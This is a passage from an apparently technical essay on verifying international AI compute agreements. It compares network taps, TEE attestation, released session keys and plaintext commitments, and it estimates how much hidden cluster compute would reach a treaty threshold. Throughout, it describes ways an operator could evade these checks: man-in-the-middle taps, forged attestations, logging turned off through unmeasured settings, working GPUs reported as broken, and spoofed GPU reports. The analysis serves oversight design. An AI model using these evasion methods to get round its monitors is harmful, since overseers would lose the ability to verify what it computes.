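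Building the guarantee processor into new accelerators would be slow. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take 1 to 4 years to change the leading designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old ones in frontier development. If a manufacturer had started when they published in April 2025, the transition would finish between about the end of 2028 and early 2033. Adding a separate device to existing servers would be faster, but an operator could detach it more easily.

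### An active tap as an endpoint

An active tap could take part in the handshake and turn one encrypted session into two. It would decrypt each message from one end, hash the plaintext, and re-encrypt it for the other end. Cankaya mentions this as a possible workaround for TEE traffic and expects it to be complex and add some overhead.

The earlier Diffie-Hellman example shows how it would work. The driver's private value was 6, the GPU's was 15, and they agreed on the secret 2. Suppose a tap between them replaces both public values with its own, 17, which it computed from the private value 7. The driver and the GPU then arrive at different secrets:

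$$17^{6} \bmod 23 = 12 \qquad\qquad 17^{15} \bmod 23 = 15$$

The tap can compute both and so can read everything.

SPDM's handshake is designed to stop this. The GPU signs a transcript that contains 17, the value it received, and 19, the value it sent. The driver sent 8 and received 17, so the signature doesn't match the driver's transcript and the driver ends the session. The tap can therefore work only if somebody changes the software to accept the tap's own identity. A tenant could make that change for a link between two of its servers. For a private AI service, each user's device would have to accept a session that ends outside the TEE, breaking the service's promise that sessions end inside it.

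The tap could also change messages, since it holds both session keys. For active taps in general, Cankaya proposes putting passive taps on both sides so that the operator can compare what enters with what leaves. This comparison is harder on an encrypted link, because the two ciphertexts differ even if the tap leaves the messages unchanged, so whoever compares them needs the session keys too. Cankaya also leaves open whether engineers can build TLS into simple, formally verified hardware without any software.

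The operator would quickly notice if the tap broke down. Cankaya estimates that a 256-GPU unit selling 50 billion tokens a day at $2 per million earns $100,000 daily, and the failure of an active tap on its only outside link could halt all of that income.

### Releasing keys from inside the TEE

The tenant can load a recording program into the confidential virtual machine along with the model. The program would save session keys before the virtual machine deletes them:

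1. The operator, tenant and verifier agree on the virtual machine's software, including the recorder.
2. The tenant releases the model's decryption key only after attestation confirms that this software has loaded.
3. The recorder copies each session key and encrypts the copy so that only the verification cluster can open it. It also sends the verifier a commitment to the key.
4. A tap hashes the ciphertext on the link. The operator stores the ciphertext and the sealed key but can read neither.
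5. After a challenge, the operator feeds both into the verification cluster, which opens the key, decrypts the data and recomputes the workload.

On the H100 this seems possible without new hardware, because the virtual machine holds a copy of every PCIe key. A recorder could capture the keys much as Gu and colleagues captured CUDA's. It could save only CUDA's 16 copy-engine keys, which would keep the driver's control traffic unreadable, or save the shared secret, which would expose all 44 keys. It would also have to save every replacement key. This is an inference from how the H100 handles its keys. Gu and colleagues studied the system's security and did not build a way to release keys to an inspector.

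The verification cluster can test released keys, unlike most evidence from a TEE. An arbitrary wrong key won't decrypt the ciphertext that the tap hashed, and the logged commitment stops the operator from swapping keys later. This test doesn't require the verifier to trust the chip's manufacturer. Attestation mainly protects the tenant, who wants to know that the recorder seals the keys for the cluster and doesn't give them to the operator.

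The PCIe keys are of limited use to a verifier because network taps can't reach the traffic they protect. The operator could save the ciphertext from the bounce buffer, but unless there is an independent hash of that ciphertext, the operator could later produce an invented recording and a matching key. It would be more useful for the recorder to save the keys to TLS and IPsec sessions that end in the virtual machine. Like the PCIe keys, these are in software that the tenant chooses, but the traffic they protect crosses links where a verifier can place a tap.

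Anyone who stole the verification cluster's key could open every sealed session key, so the recorded sessions lose forward secrecy under this scheme. The operator and verifier could reduce the risk by splitting the cluster's key so that neither could use it alone, and by replacing it often.

### Releasing commitments to plaintext

The recorder could instead hash each message before encryption and send the verifier only the hash. The tenant would keep the plaintext for a later challenge, and the session keys would never leave the TEE. This also works if the virtual machine can't read the link's key, since the virtual machine still has the plaintext.

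Short messages need extra protection. If an answer is either "yes" or "no", a verifier can hash both words and see which hash matches. Cankaya warns of such dictionary attacks on tap hashes and suggests dividing the data so that nobody can try all the possibilities. A recorder could also add a long random number to each message before hashing it, and the tenant would store that number with the plaintext.

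Plaintext commitments are weaker evidence than keys. Without the session key, the cluster can't check that the ciphertext on the link contained the hashed plaintext. The evidence therefore depends on trusting the attested recorder, and so on trusting the manufacturer. An operator who forged the attestation could submit hashes of harmless conversations that never took place, and each would match a recomputation.

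### When the operator is also the tenant

On an H100, whoever chooses the virtual machine's software also decides whether the machine keeps the keys. Cankaya's statement that nobody can recover keys managed entirely inside a TEE applies to a cloud host, but an AI company that owns its cluster also chooses the software inside the TEE.

| | Cloud host with an outside tenant | Operator running its own models |
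|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the virtual machine's software | Tenant | Operator |
| Who could save the H100's PCIe keys | Tenant | Operator |
| What "we don't have the key" may mean | The host never had access to it | The operator chose not to save it |
| Whom a rule on saving keys should bind | Tenant, through its contract or national law | Operator |

This too is an inference from Gu and colleagues' experiments, and it applies to newer machines only if they handle keys in the same way. The inference matters because most frontier developers would probably be inspected for their own workloads. If a developer operating its own machines has agreed to save keys and then fails to produce one, the verifier can treat the missing key as it would on any other link where the operator holds the keys.

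A private AI service is an exception, because users' devices check its software before sending it data. If Apple added a recorder to Private Cloud Compute, outside experts could see the change and users could decide whether to accept it. Apple could not secretly start saving keys for an inspector without breaking the system that makes the service private.

### Unknowns for NVLink and inline PCIe encryption

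NVIDIA has not published which component creates the NVLink keys on Blackwell. If the driver in the virtual machine creates them and sends them to the GPUs, a recorder could save copies. If the GPUs agree on keys directly, only NVIDIA could add a way to release them, by changing the firmware. The recorder can't easily hash the plaintext, because data sent between two GPUs doesn't pass through the virtual machine. It would have to copy samples out of GPU memory, and nobody has reported how much that would slow a large workload.

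With inline PCIe encryption, the tenant's driver no longer handles the keys, so the tenant probably can't save them. The tenant could still commit to the plaintext, since data moving between CPU and GPU begins or ends in the virtual machine's memory. Moving from bounce buffers to inline encryption would therefore leave the tenant with only plaintext commitments, which are weaker evidence than saved keys.

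### Running the check inside the TEE

If the check runs in the TEE, nobody outside has to read the traffic. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes software that passes every request through safety filters, records how much computation it used, and regularly adds a summary to a tamper-evident public log. The verifier reviews the software once and then uses attestation to check that each machine has loaded it. Another private system could handle flagged conversations, so neither the company nor the inspector would need to read ordinary ones.

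Baker and colleagues describe a related idea, in which the chip signs a certificate stating, for example, that a particular model produced a particular output from a particular input. Developers have released a limited version as open source. In a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute used confidential computing to run safety tests without exposing confidential data.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes signed meters. The chip would count its clock cycles or operations and sign the total with a key unique to the device. The signed total could show whether a training run passed a legal threshold, but not what the model was learning.

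Attestation's biggest weakness is that it covers only what somebody thought to measure. Gloria Z cites the security firm Trail of Bits, whose audit of WhatsApp's private AI system found that settings outside the measurement could change how the software behaved. An operator could load the approved program and turn off its logging through such a setting. The attestation report would still be valid because the program's hash would be unchanged. Showing that a safety filter is loaded also doesn't prove that the system uses it. Tinfoil, which sells private AI services, reduces this risk with a small startup program that enforces an approved configuration before anything else runs.

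*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that attesting AI workloads still needs research before governments could rely on it. One reason it gives is that GPUs don't support confidential computing across several chips. This is out of date, since Hopper and Blackwell servers can now protect eight GPUs together, but the conclusion still holds for frontier training, which uses thousands of GPUs across many servers.

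### Cankaya and Gloria Z on whom to trust

Cankaya and Gloria Z agree that the manufacturer is the main problem but propose different solutions. Cankaya would bypass the manufacturer by recording traffic with simple devices outside the chips and checking it in a separate cluster, so that each government could rely on its own hardware. Gloria Z would improve the chips until outsiders could check them, because TEEs can offer both privacy and supervision.

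Gloria Z's case for TEEs starts with products that companies already sell. Apple, Google, WhatsApp and Tinfoil have built private AI services because customers want them, and each service already lets outsiders check which software is running. An inspector could use the same process. Taps would require governments to impose new equipment on companies, while TEEs would build on technology that companies have a commercial reason to improve. Gloria Z also worries that governments will use AI safety to justify mass surveillance, and a system that stores every conversation for later inspection gives them an obvious opportunity.

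Cankaya argues that privacy is protected because the data stays in the operator's facility and the verifier sees only hashes and verdicts. This protects customers from the foreign verifier better than from their own government, which could order the operator to hand over the stored conversations. Gloria Z has the stronger argument here, at least for services that would otherwise keep no record.

Cankaya's objection about trust is harder to answer, because whoever certifies a chip's identity key can also forge its reports. Gloria Z agrees, and calls the origin of those keys the hardest part of TEE hardware to accept. One suggested remedy is a physically unclonable function, a circuit that derives a key from tiny variations in the silicon, so that the manufacturer doesn't have to generate the key and write it into the chip. Gloria Z also recognises that commercial demand will lead companies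 to secure their products only up to a point, because a business gains little from defending its product against a determined state.

Gloria Z's main proposed remedy is open hardware. Projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra already publish designs for security chips, and Google's Chromebooks use some open designs. But a published design doesn't prove that the factory followed it. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of ways to check chip manufacturing, which found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. An attacker could, for example, alter the chemical treatment of a few transistors without changing the visible layout.

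Baker and colleagues see advantages in both features built into the chip and devices outside it, such as taps. Built-in features can report the chip's computations directly, while outside devices have to infer them, which leaves more room for evasion. But a flaw in a chip's permanent circuits can't be repaired, and replacing a chip costs much more than replacing a tap. Replacing 4 million H100s, roughly the number of data-centre GPUs that NVIDIA shipped in 2023, would cost about $120 billion at $30,000 each.

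FlexHEG is a compromise between the two positions. It needs an open and auditable chip, as Gloria Z wants, but only for the small guarantee processor, so the accelerator can remain closed. Gloria Z also describes a scheme that combines taps and TEEs. Encrypted traffic passes through a gateway, the inspector picks packets at random, and the operator reruns the matching workloads in confidential virtual machines. The operator uses a Merkle tree, which combines many hashes into one, to prove that each packet belongs to an earlier commitment. For a million packets, each proof needs only about 20 hashes.

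For an agreement between rival states, Cankaya's approach seems the safer starting point because it doesn't depend on a manufacturer that answers to one of them. A national regulator that trusts the chip's manufacturer has much less reason to give up the privacy that TEEs provide.

### The rest of the cluster

A virtual machine can pass every test while another one in the same building does something forbidden. Gloria Z gives the example of a host that starts a second confidential virtual machine with a different model and no logging. The hardware isolates the two, so the approved virtual machine can't detect the other. The operator could submit honest reports that seem to account for every GPU and still use 1% of the cluster for secret work.

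In the example, the cluster has 10,000 GPUs, each performing $10^{15}$ operations per second. One percent of them would perform

$$10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 10^{15} = 10^{17}\ \text{operations per second}$$

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has proposed a treaty with a strict threshold of $10^{24}$ operations. The hidden GPUs would reach it in

$$\frac{10^{24}}{10^{17}} = 10^{7}\ \text{seconds} \approx 116\ \text{days}$$

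Gloria Z rounds this to about 100 days. If the GPUs sustained only 40% of that speed, they would need about 290 days. Larger clusters make the problem worse:

| GPUs in the cluster | Hidden share | Time to reach $10^{24}$ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | 1% | 116 days |
| 10,000 | 10% | 12 days |
| 200,000 | 1% | 6 days |

Checking more of the declared records doesn't reveal secret work, because that work leaves no record to sample. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that a data centre would instead have to show that it has too few unverified chip-hours for a violation. At full speed, $10^{24}$ operations take about 278,000 GPU-hours. A cluster of 10,000 GPUs provides 87.6 million GPU-hours a year, so the verifier would have to account for all but 0.32% of them. With 200,000 GPUs, the unaccounted share could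 be no more than 0.016%.

Ordinary breakdowns could use up that margin. Cankaya and colleagues estimate about 96 hardware failures a day in a cluster of 200,000 GPUs. If each failure took one GPU out of service for eight hours, the lost time would total about 280,000 GPU-hours a year, slightly more than the secret training run needs. An operator could hide the whole run by reporting working GPUs as broken, unless the verifier could check them another way.

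One possible safeguard is to demand fresh attestation reports from randomly chosen GPUs at unpredictable times. If 1% of the GPUs were doing secret work, 300 demands would have a 95% chance of reaching at least one of them. This works only if the operator has no time to restore the approved software before answering and the report identifies the virtual machine using the GPU. TEE.fail shows how to get around the second condition by presenting one computer's GPU report as another's.

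Baker and colleagues propose making the signed certificates compulsory. The chip would start only with firmware that issues a certificate for every workload, so the operator couldn't leave any workload out. This depends on secure boot that nobody can switch off, and on trusting whoever approves the firmware. If the verifier didn't trust the manufacturer, it might be possible to transfer the authority to approve firmware to a chosen verifier.

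Encryption between accelerators could also help here, although it makes the traffic harder to read. O'Gara and colleagues suggest giving each chip a cryptographic identity and issuing link keys only to an approved group of chips. A chip outside the group couldn't join a large training run, and the list of issued keys would show which chips could work together. An attacker might still get around the limit by compromising a few devices to pass averaged training results between two separate groups. Chips could also exchange data through the CPU, which would be slower.

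Outside measurements, such as power readings and traffic volumes, can narrow the gap without relying on the chips' own reports. Gloria Z also suggests having a GPU run a quick calculation on the model it reports having in memory, because a GPU that had loaded something else couldn't return the result in time.

Taps can also miss traffic, because a whole frontier training run could stay inside one group of TPUs or, as Cankaya warns, one planned NVIDIA rack with 576 GPUs. The operator would still have to send instructions and data in and take the result out, so Cankaya relies on taps at the edge of the building and on the storage network to catch those transfers.

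### Choosing by type of link

The table is for a verifier that doesn't fully trust the manufacturer. If the verifier does fully trust the manufacturer, checks inside the TEE become a reasonable alternative for every row, but they still have to cover the rest of the cluster.

| Link | Best choice before the session begins | If that isn't possible |
|---|---|---|
| User to ordinary AI service | Tap after TLS ends | Save the TLS keys |
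| User to private AI service | Have published, attested software release sealed session keys | Check inside the TEE and measure traffic volume |
| Server to server, encrypted inside confidential virtual machines | Have the virtual machines save the TLS or IPsec keys | Let the operator's network cards encrypt instead, and save their keys |
| CPU to GPU, bounce buffer | Save the keys, if something independent can hash the ciphertext | Commit to the plaintext |
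| CPU to GPU, inline PCIe encryption | Commit to the plaintext | Switch the encryption off and install a physical probe |
| GPU to GPU, encrypted NVLink | Leave NVLink unencrypted, if a switch or repeater can copy the traffic | Rely on taps at the building's edge and on the storage network |
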